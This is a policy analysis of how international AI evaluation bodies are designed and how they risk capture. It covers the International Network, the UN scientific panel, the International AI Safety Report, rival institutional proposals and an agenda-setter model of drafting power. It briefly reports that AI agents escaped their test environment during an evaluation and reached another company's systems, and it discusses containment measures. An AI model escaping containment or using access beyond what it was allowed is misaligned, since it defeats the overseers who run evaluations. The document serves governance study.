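# The design of independent technical bodies for international AI evaluation, and the risk of their capture

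## What joint AI evaluation is and why governments need someone to prepare it

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. The companies that build these systems test them before release, and some governments have set up institutes that do the same. In joint evaluation, several governments agree on tests, run them together or accept each other's results. They have a motive to cooperate because AI systems cross borders. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) points out that engineers may build a system in one country and host it in another for users all over the world, and that each place applies different rules to it.

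Suppose ten governments want a joint test of whether a new AI model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Their ministers could agree to that quickly. Before any minister sees a draft, though, someone has to choose the tasks, set the pass mark and write the sentence that reports the result.

The mix of tasks and the number of tries allowed can determine whether a model passes an evaluation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of easy break-in exercises and 20 per cent of hard ones, and a model passes if it solves fewer than half the tasks. With 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, it solves 38 of 50 and fails. With 10 easy and 40 hard, it solves 17 of 50 and passes. If the testers instead give it ten tries at each hard task and count one success as a solution, its chance of solving each rises from 20 per cent to roughly 89 per cent, assuming the tries are independent,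 and it fails the second test too. None of these versions involves cheating. A competent expert could defend either mix, since hard tasks resemble an attack on a well-defended network and easy ones resemble what an amateur would attempt.

The wording of the results matters about as much. "The model solved 17 of 50 tasks without human help" and "the test found no serious cyber capability" could both describe the same test run, and a minister who has only ten minutes to read about it will remember the second.

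These choices fall to a technical body, meaning any group of experts or officials that prepares, runs or interprets evaluations for governments. A drafting body writes the first text of a rule, standard, report or test plan, before governments discuss it. A secretariat is the permanent or hosted staff that organises meetings, prepares papers and keeps the work going between sessions. One office can be both a drafting body and a secretariat. Neither needs a vote to matter, because both take part in agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions and options reach the decision-makers, and in what form. For example, ministers who receive a result of 17 out of 50 will argue about what to do with a model that passed, and probably won't ask whether ten tries would have been fairer than one.

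### Delegation to people who know more

Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent relationship. The principals, here the governments, have the authority and want something done, and the agents, here the experts, do it for them. Governments delegate because the experts know more than they do about how models behave and how tests go wrong.

But the same gap in knowledge makes the agent hard to supervise. The minister can't tell whether the 40 hard tasks reflected a judgement about real attacks or a wish to let the model pass. To find out, she would need a second set of experts, who may well have the same training and former employers as the first. She can demand reports and cut budgets, which helps, but each check takes money or time, and she would still know less than the agent.

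Having ten principals makes supervision harder still. If the governments disagree about how much risk is tolerable, the drafters can choose among all the texts that the ten would accept. Each government may also assume that another one is reading the annexes. The technical body also depends on parties it doesn't control for model access, which covers what an evaluator may use, from ordinary queries to the system's internal workings, and the terms of that use. Developers control this access, and their home governments can interfere with it. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to their models, according to the bdnews24 report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). While the block lasted, the institute could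 not test those models early, however skilled its staff were.

Capture is the steady diversion of a body's decisions from its public purpose to the interest of a company, state, funder or professional group. A captured body's decisions serve the same interest year after year, whereas a single mistake, such as a badly chosen set of tasks, can hurt a developer as easily as help it. Capture doesn't require bribery. Testers who need a developer's goodwill to get next year's model have a reason to be gentle with this year's.

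### Four jobs that bodies may combine

The damage capture could do depends on the work governments have delegated. Proposals for "an international AI body" tend to conflate four jobs that need different people and different powers.

Summarising science is the lightest of these tasks. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, a group of 40 scientists and other experts, to write an annual report that synthesises existing research, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records. Such a panel can shape which dangers governments take seriously without needing access to a model.

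Writing test standards means deciding what to test, how to test it and how to score the results. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, already does related work. Its security standards group went from 8 to 25 work items on AI agents in a year, according to Biometric Update. A standard can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but somebody else has to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties are.

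Running tests takes computers, staff and model access. National institutes do most of the testing, and the International Network, an association of such institutes, works on making their methods comparable. Verifying compliance is a separate task. A verifier checks whether a developer has done what it promised or what the law requires, which may include checking that the model on sale is the one that was tested. In a November paper summarised by Biometric Update, the legal scholar Federico Fusco argues that a risk rating should cover the model as customers will use it and should be revisited after updates. A verifier has to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation if it has no right of entry and those who fail face no consequences.

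There are reasons for one body to both set standards and test models against them. Expertise is scarce, and people who run tests learn quickly which standards are unworkable. But a body that tests models against its own standards has little incentive to announce that they are poor. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, leaned towards separating the two jobs when he proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards on 26 September. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for verification. He suggested starting more modestly, with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and on reporting incidents across borders. The convention would still have to settle whether one country must recognise another's evaluation, and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

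### Where things stand in December 2026

No global body has binding authority to evaluate AI models. The European Union's AI Act and California law impose binding duties on developers, each within its own territory, while the US federal process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Everything else from autumn 2026 is a declaration, letter, proposal or talk.

The burst of activity followed a series of accidents. In July, during an evaluation, agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European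 Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. And they ask UN member states to "explore" a single institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

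Støre compared the idea to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison makes the Call sound stronger than its current text. The Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and obliges nobody to test anything, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day. He also encouraged outside experts, including those from frontier laboratories, to engage with the UN Panel, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. This is a sensible way for the Panel to learn what is happening inside the laboratories, but it also gives the laboratories a way to influence the Panel.

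Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thought the whole approach a detour. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while European and American authorities could already hold developers liable under existing law. He may be right about the speed, but regulators and courts would still need evidence of what a model can do. His objection is therefore a stronger argument against a new institution than against evaluation.

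On 13 October, a group of scientists asked for a narrower kind of international body. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to the dpa-AFX report *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They were concerned with containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. They want organisations to start by cutting models with cyberattack skills off from all outside networks. The body would standardise safer ways to connect such models and keep a record of containment failures, to be made public eventually. It would not judge how dangerous a model is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to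 deal with rogue systems.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November added companies as signatories. The version on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Britain and France, which were absent in September, signed this time. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit noted.

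The Declaration covers evaluation in more detail than the Call but makes weaker commitments. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The Call's signatories wanted mandatory testing, whereas the developers in Paris undertook only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. The Declaration proposes no new evaluation institution, but it recognises that existing networks, including the International Network, can help make methods and results comparable.

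The text commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" to establishing the framework together, so the companies being tested would help write it. It sets no deadline and names no drafting body. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. That seems fair about enforcement, but the framework may still matter a good deal, since governments that later want binding rules will probably start from whatever test methods already exist.

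In mid-November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA (2026). The warning mechanism, which Bessent had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, was not yet operational. Back from Shenzhen on 20 November, Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions no agreement on testing.

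The United States objects more to global control of AI than to testing. In February it and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the UN Panel, while 117 countries voted in favour, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report published by Global Times. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift towards global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same administration also secured a White House accord in which six companies, including Google and Meta,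 accepted voluntary safety measures. A joint regime that includes the United States is therefore more likely to begin with shared methods than with inspectors.

Many governments besides the United States have opposed particular UN texts. On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. Norway, whose prime minister had launched the Call two months earlier, voted against. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before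 that process had held any substantive discussion. This complaint about agenda-setting came from governments that mostly favour more oversight of AI. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

The Assembly has also planned an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build political support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's political forum on the subject. The Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a wider UN review in September 2027. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), expects that task to shape the roadmap, the choice of themes and how the consultations run. Governments were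 still divided over what institutional form AI governance should take when the first Dialogue ended, so the co-chairs will be choosing themes without agreement on that question.

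## How the existing bodies were set up

Governments disagree about whether to create a new institution, but three existing bodies do some of the preparatory work: the International Network, the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned the report in 2023 to summarise research on the risks of the most advanced systems.

The founders of the existing bodies made very different choices about who picks the people, employs the staff, pays for the work and approves the final text. Anyone who wants to distort a body's work will try to influence at least one of these decisions.

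### The International Network

Ten members founded the Network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) still listed Germany and Italy among the countries forming it, but not Kenya. Germany and Italy did not get their own seats, although both belong to the EU. The Network is based on an agreement among its members, not a treaty, so a government can ignore its advice or stop attending without breaking any law.

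The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name after meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. In its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also suit governments that are willing to measure AI systems but dislike the word "safety".

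At the same meeting Britain became Network Coordinator. The press release describes the role only vaguely, as "helping shape" the members' work on measurement. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a blog post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain would spend 2026 leading the effort to turn the members' discussions into detailed documentation of best practice. So the coordinator drafts documents as well as organising meetings. In San Diego, the participants could not agree on how flexible the templates for evaluation reports should be. Whoever writes the documentation will have to choose wording on such points, and the other members will then be reacting to that wording.

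Neither announcement mentions a central office or a common budget, so the cost of coordination presumably falls on Britain's AISI. This arrangement spares the members from negotiating over contributions or hiring staff, and the people writing the guidance test models themselves and know what goes wrong. But AISI is also one of the ten members, with its own methods and its own relationships with developers, so when it writes guidance on best practice, it is judging its own work along with everyone else's. The Network also depends on the British government's willingness to keep funding it.

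### The UN Panel

The UN Panel took about two years to create. An advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 recommended it, and in September 2024 governments wrote the idea into the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations over its terms. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led the advisory body's research, called the process arduous in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The General Assembly adopted the negotiated terms by consensus on 26 August 2025.

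The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't represent a government or an employer. Their annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add short thematic briefs when they see a need. Military AI is outside their remit.

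The Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria, hold an open call and send the Assembly a list of 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The ITU, UNESCO (the agency for education, science and culture) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Secretary-General had to give governments' nominations "due consideration" but could choose others.

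The Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats, so it could do little except accept or refuse the list, and it accepted. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate objected to the Panel's mandate and to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members. The complaint about transparency has some force. Anyone could apply, but the most important step, cutting 2,600 names to 40, took place inside the UN system.

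Governments had their own worries about the UN system. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for a shrinking pot of donations and lobby governments to expand their mandates. He negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes that governments wanted the UN to supply administration and logistics but stay out of the content. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system.

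The head of that office, Amandeep Gill, nonetheless coordinates the secretariat, and the ITU and UNESCO contribute staff. The three bodies that screened the applicants therefore now provide the staff who support those selected. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but it may give "substantive support" when the Panel asks. That could include searching the literature or preparing text, which goes well beyond the logistics that governments had in mind.

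Governments refused to provide new money for the Panel, which made it likely to depend on donors. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources". According to the UN transcript of a February press conference, a reporter told Guterres that "there are no resources" and that the UN expected to run out of money in July. Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found for a purpose of global interest. The resolution also encourages states, companies and foundations to donate, provided that the contributions are made public, and it doesn't exclude AI developers.

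The negotiators also left the UN Panel's rules of procedure blank. Oweke explains that they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, making decisions and approving reports. The UN Panel has no plenary, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must decide these matters themselves. At the first meeting, on 3 March, Guterres gave the members a few months to establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They had four months to write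 both the rules and a preliminary report, which they presented on 1 July.

The lack of procedure makes the Panel fast. On 21 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, it published its first thematic brief, which covered the incident, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment cycle, but much of that time goes on reviewing drafts, and Oweke points out that the UN Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

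Rich and developing countries disagreed most about how much influence governments should have. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such link and mostly got their way. Governments can't edit the Panel's reports, but they kept the power to decide whether the reports continue. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, roughly halfway through the members' three-year terms.

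### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not judge how independent the Panel was. The Panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund), but the researchers found no amounts, no split between cash and help in kind, no conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that these gaps were not evidence of capture. They wanted the Panel to publish its methods and disagreements, and wanted states to pool their donations and separate the scientists from the secretariat.

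They also doubted the Panel's independence from states, but this criticism looks weaker. The resolution includes no step for governments to approve the text. The co-chairs only have to update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, and according to the Panel's FAQ, the UN does not review or approve the findings.

The complaint about money is stronger, because the Panel's list of donors doesn't show how much each one gave. Readers can't tell a government that bought a few plane tickets from one that paid half the budget. The Panel may well have complied with the resolution, since the list does make contributions public in a narrow sense. The resolution also requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it doesn't require anyone to publish what they disclose.

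The public can easily check who employs a member, but not what shares or research grants the member holds. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology companies. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that when a journalist asked her about warnings that AI could kill everyone, at an event in New York in September, she answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio and Ressa also called for calmer language that day, so there is no particular reason to think her employer influenced the remark, but anyone who wants to discount it can do so because her job is public.

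The donors have interests too. Omidyar Network, the group to which the fund belongs, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a disclosure of the purchase by the Guardian, which did not give the size of the stake. So one of the Panel's four named donors is linked to an investment in a company whose products the Panel assesses. How much this matters depends on the sums involved, which the critics could not find. Tech Policy Press, which published the critics' article, has also received Omidyar money, and one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Both disclosures appear at the foot of the article.

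Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after Byline Times investigated links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgement does not settle who must step aside, or when. Since then, the Panel does not seem to have announced that it has adopted rules of procedure or begun to publish its members' declarations.

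Tucker and colleagues also objected that the preliminary report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though the report itself warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Better accounts would not fix this. The Panel can't easily avoid relying on such evidence, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and developers produce much of the research on the newest models. It could, however, explain how far it trusts each kind of evidence.

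### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has the simplest of the three arrangements. Britain announced it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and commissioned Bengio to chair it. AISI hosted the work and supplied the secretariat for the first edition. An Expert Advisory Panel advises the chair, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Its members are nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

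Britain set the procedures unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). Government nominees comment on the drafts but can't force him to make changes. If they fail to persuade him, they can have their dissent noted in the report. Ireland's nominee did this in the interim edition, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative".

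Bengio and his writers took six months to produce the interim edition and published the first full report in January 2025. They gave up breadth to work that quickly. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The writers covered risks but not benefits, and they used only published sources, with no way to include classified or proprietary data. The arrangement also depends heavily on one person, whom a single government chose.

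| | International Network | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it, and how | Ten members, by agreement, November 2024 | UN General Assembly, by resolution, August 2025 | UK, by commission, November 2023 |
| Who picks the people | Each member sends its own | Secretary-General proposes 40 names; Assembly appoints them | UK chose the chair; governments nominate advisers |
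| Who runs the secretariat | UK, as coordinator | UN digital office, with ITU and UNESCO staff | UK's AISI |
| Who pays | No common budget announced | Existing UN resources and four named donors | UK provides the secretariat |
| Who sets the work plan | Members, at their meetings | The Panel, within its mandate and the Dialogue's calendar | The chair, within British procedures |
| Who approves the output | Members, apparently by consensus | The Panel; no published voting rule | The chair |

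The same names recur across the columns. AISI coordinates the Network and has hosted the Safety Report, while Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Pouget and colleagues recommended that international reports share some experts and staff so that each group can learn from the other, but warned against entangling the two. If the Safety Report and the UN Panel both concluded that agents had become harder to control, a minister who treated them as independent bodies would overestimate how strongly one confirmed the other, because Bengio helped to lead both.

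### What the proposed designs give up

Several groups of researchers proposed designs before the UN Panel existed. The four main proposals agree mainly that governments shouldn't ask one institution to do everything. This agreement should carry less weight than it would from four separate groups, because Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote three of the proposals and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge also wrote three, one of them alone.

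After a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues made the fullest case that designing an international body to assess AI involves trade-offs. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but involving them takes time and invites bargaining over the text. Insisting on peer-reviewed research makes a report more reliable but leaves out the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves. Covering everything that matters to 193 countries would draw attention away from the risks of advanced AI.

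The proposal was for two reports. Governments and scientists would write the first together at the UN over several years, covering benefits as well as risks. The process would be like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Independent scientists would write the second every year, only on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would at most endorse the list of questions. If a new model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the scientists could publish their assessment within the year. The UN process would take much longer, but governments would find its conclusions harder to disown. The offices producing the two reports could hold joint events and sign a formal agreement, but neither would have to wait for the other or match its findings.

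The second report needed a host, and the paper rated three candidates on competence, independence, inclusiveness and "robustness", meaning the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes. The OECD did best on competence, with a long record of annual expert reports. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did well on independence and inclusiveness but had weaker funding. The network of AI safety institutes, which was still forming, was rated "weak" on inclusiveness and "strong" on robustness, because a small, technical and friendly group seemed unlikely to have serious disputes. That last rating now looks too high, since the American block on early model access for Britain's institute was a dispute between two of the Network's members.

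The UN built something close to what Pouget and colleagues advised against. Its Panel consists of scientists and other experts who work under UN auspices, report every year on almost every aspect of AI and need no government's approval for their text. Pouget and colleagues feared that such a body would dilute the material on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The material on risks has not been diluted so far. Tucker and colleagues instead complain that the preliminary report dwells on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms of existing systems much less. The Panel's legitimacy with governments is harder to judge. States approved its members by a large majority in February, which was a respectable start, but that vote did not test whether they would accept an unwelcome finding.

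A rival design for the Panel would have given governments a say over its annual report but kept them out of the research. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) described a council of 40 states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Four working groups of similar size would do most of the research, and each could include up to three people with industry ties. They would publish preliminary drafts twice a year without waiting for the council. The council would be involved at the end, when states could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, change its wording by a two-thirds majority, and approve the whole report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

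The voting rules would protect the experts less than they seem to. If all 40 states vote, changing a sentence takes 27 votes, so 14 states that dislike a sentence can't remove it themselves. But approving the report also takes 27 votes, so the same 14 could block approval until the experts agreed to cut the sentence. The experts would keep control of the text only if the 14 cared more about having a report than about the sentence. In return, the council would get governments used to reading and defending the report, which the actual Panel has no formal way to do. The proposal would also have kept people with direct industry ties off the central committee, whereas the actual Panel has a single tier of 40 members, four of whom have such ties.

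The third proposal concerned the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. Each host had improvised its own organisation. The early hosts happened to know a lot about advanced AI, but *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that later hosts might not. It proposed a hybrid secretariat, in which a small permanent team would serve every summit and each host would add its own staff. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika". The permanent team would keep track of past commitments, and the host would keep the final say over its own summit's results. Such a team is cheap and can move quickly, but it could become more influential than its size suggests, since every new host would depend on it to explain how things work.

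The memo also divides the participants into two groups. A core group of leading AI countries would handle the governance of advanced AI, choose the hosts and set its own agenda. The leading AI companies would join this group, as observers if only countries could be members. A wider group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. This design puts expertise and speed first, but it would give the countries in the wider group little say over the rules for the most powerful systems, even though they would feel the effects. Two of the memo's many authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would gain a seat. The memo lists its authors' affiliations and states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation.

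Belfield's proposal goes furthest, to an international agency that could inspect data centres. It also allows the most time, as he expects the whole process to take years or decades. He sets out five stages. National institutes run the first evaluations of frontier models, then develop their Network, and governments use the summits to agree on safeguards. An agency begins to monitor compliance and try out inspections only after that. Starting with national institutes lets a few friendly countries with good technical staff begin without waiting for a treaty.

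The agency's power would come from a companion agreement barring countries without certified rules for frontier AI from importing the most advanced computer chips. Belfield thinks this could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, while the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He concedes that the case weakens if developers learn to train leading models with less computing power or to spread the work over many sites. The plan would also need the support of the United States, whose export controls it builds on and whose president has rejected global control of AI.

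As of December 2026 the first two stages are well under way, and the common framework promised in the Paris Declaration might begin the third. An agency that began inspecting in the 2030s would probably use test methods that a handful of institutes had worked out years earlier, before most countries had a say in them.

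## Why the first draft can decide the outcome

Governments can reject test methods drafted by an institute or a secretariat. But without an agreement, a government may end up with a patchwork of national tests or no test at all, rather than the method it prefers. If that outcome is bad enough, the government will accept a draft it dislikes. A drafter who knows this can propose a method that the government dislikes but will still accept.

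Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a drafter can gain this way. They modeled local referendums in the United States in which school officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. Residents who want a smaller budget can't put one on the ballot, and if the proposal fails, the schools get whatever amount the law prescribes, which is sometimes zero. Economists had usually assumed that competition between candidates would bring spending to the level the median voter wanted. Romer and Rosenthal showed that this no longer holds when only one group can make proposals. Political scientists call their theory the setter model.

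### Accept or reject

A scale from 0 to 10 can represent the strictness of a joint AI test. At 0 nobody tests anything, and at 10 a model has to pass every test anyone can think of. If governments fail to agree, the result is the reversion point, or fallback, *q*. Here *q* is 2, which might mean a few voluntary tests by developers. The pivotal government, whose consent decides whether a draft passes, wants 5 (*v*), and the drafter wants 9 (*s*). Each likes a result less the farther it is from its ideal, in either direction.

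Suppose the government can only accept or reject the draft. The fallback is three points from its ideal, so it will accept any draft within three points of that ideal, from 2 to 8. The drafter therefore proposes 8. This leaves the government no better off than with no agreement, although any draft between 2 and 8 would have been an improvement. In general, the drafter gets min(*s*, 2*v* − *q*), where 2*v* − *q* is the point as far above the government's ideal as the fallback is below it.

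A better fallback weakens the drafter. With *q* at 4, the government accepts nothing above 6, so the drafter gets 6. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The state of the old bridge shouldn't affect the new one's size, but voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is falling down. An accident like July's break-in at Hugging Face could have a similar effect on AI testing. If it convinced governments that carrying on as before was a 1 rather than a 2, the drafter could get 9, even if no government wanted stricter tests than it had wanted in June.

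In this model, most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because a basic service then survives a no vote. Governments could likewise let a secretariat run a basic test without their approval. If that raised the fallback from 2 to 4, the result would be closer to what the pivotal government wanted, even though the secretariat had gained some authority. A sunset clause could have the opposite effect. If a joint test lapses every five years unless governments renew it, the fallback at each renewal is 0, and the drafter can get its full 9. Romer and Rosenthal raised this objection to bills then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero.

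The drafter in this example wants stricter tests than the government does. A drafter close to the developers might instead prefer a 1. With the fallback at 2, this drafter can't get anything better than the fallback, so it does best by producing no acceptable draft, and it could benefit from working slowly. But if the fallback were a law blocking every untested model, which might count as a 9, the government would accept anything from 1 to 9, and the lenient drafter would get a 1.

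### Amendments, vetoes and rival drafts

Governments can usually change a text before they adopt it. Suppose the pivotal government can rewrite the draft to its ideal, *v* = 5, but loses *c* points on the same scale by doing so. It may have to hire experts to understand the scoring rules, or reopen a compromise that took months to reach. It will now accept a draft above its ideal if accepting loses it no more than amending or rejecting would. When *q* < *v* < *s*, the drafter gets min(*s*, *v* + min(*c*, *v* − *q*)), which is 6.5 if *c* is 1.5 and 5 if *c* is zero.

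| Fallback | Free amendment | Amendment costs 1.5 | No amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Governments benefit most from the right to amend when the fallback is poor. In AI testing, some parts of the text are probably harder to amend than others. A minister can change a pass mark from 50 to 40 per cent in an afternoon, but replacing the tasks means building new ones and trying them out on models, which could take months. A drafter should therefore have more lasting influence over the tasks than over the pass mark. Threat lists are somewhere in between, since anyone can add a threat, but somebody then has to devise a test for it.

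The drafter's power also depends on the voting rule. Suppose three governments have ideals of 3, 5 and 7, the fallback is 2, and they can't amend the draft. If two votes are enough, the drafter still gets 8, because the governments at 5 and 7 both accept it. If all three have to agree, the drafter must settle for 4, because the government at 3 is only one point from the fallback and accepts nothing higher. Requiring unanimity limits the drafter a great deal, but it also leaves the other two governments with a weaker test than either wanted. Under that rule, a government that was happy with 2 would block any change. The International Network appears to work by consensus, which protects its members from an ambitious coordinator and gives the most influence to whichever member minds least if nothing changes.

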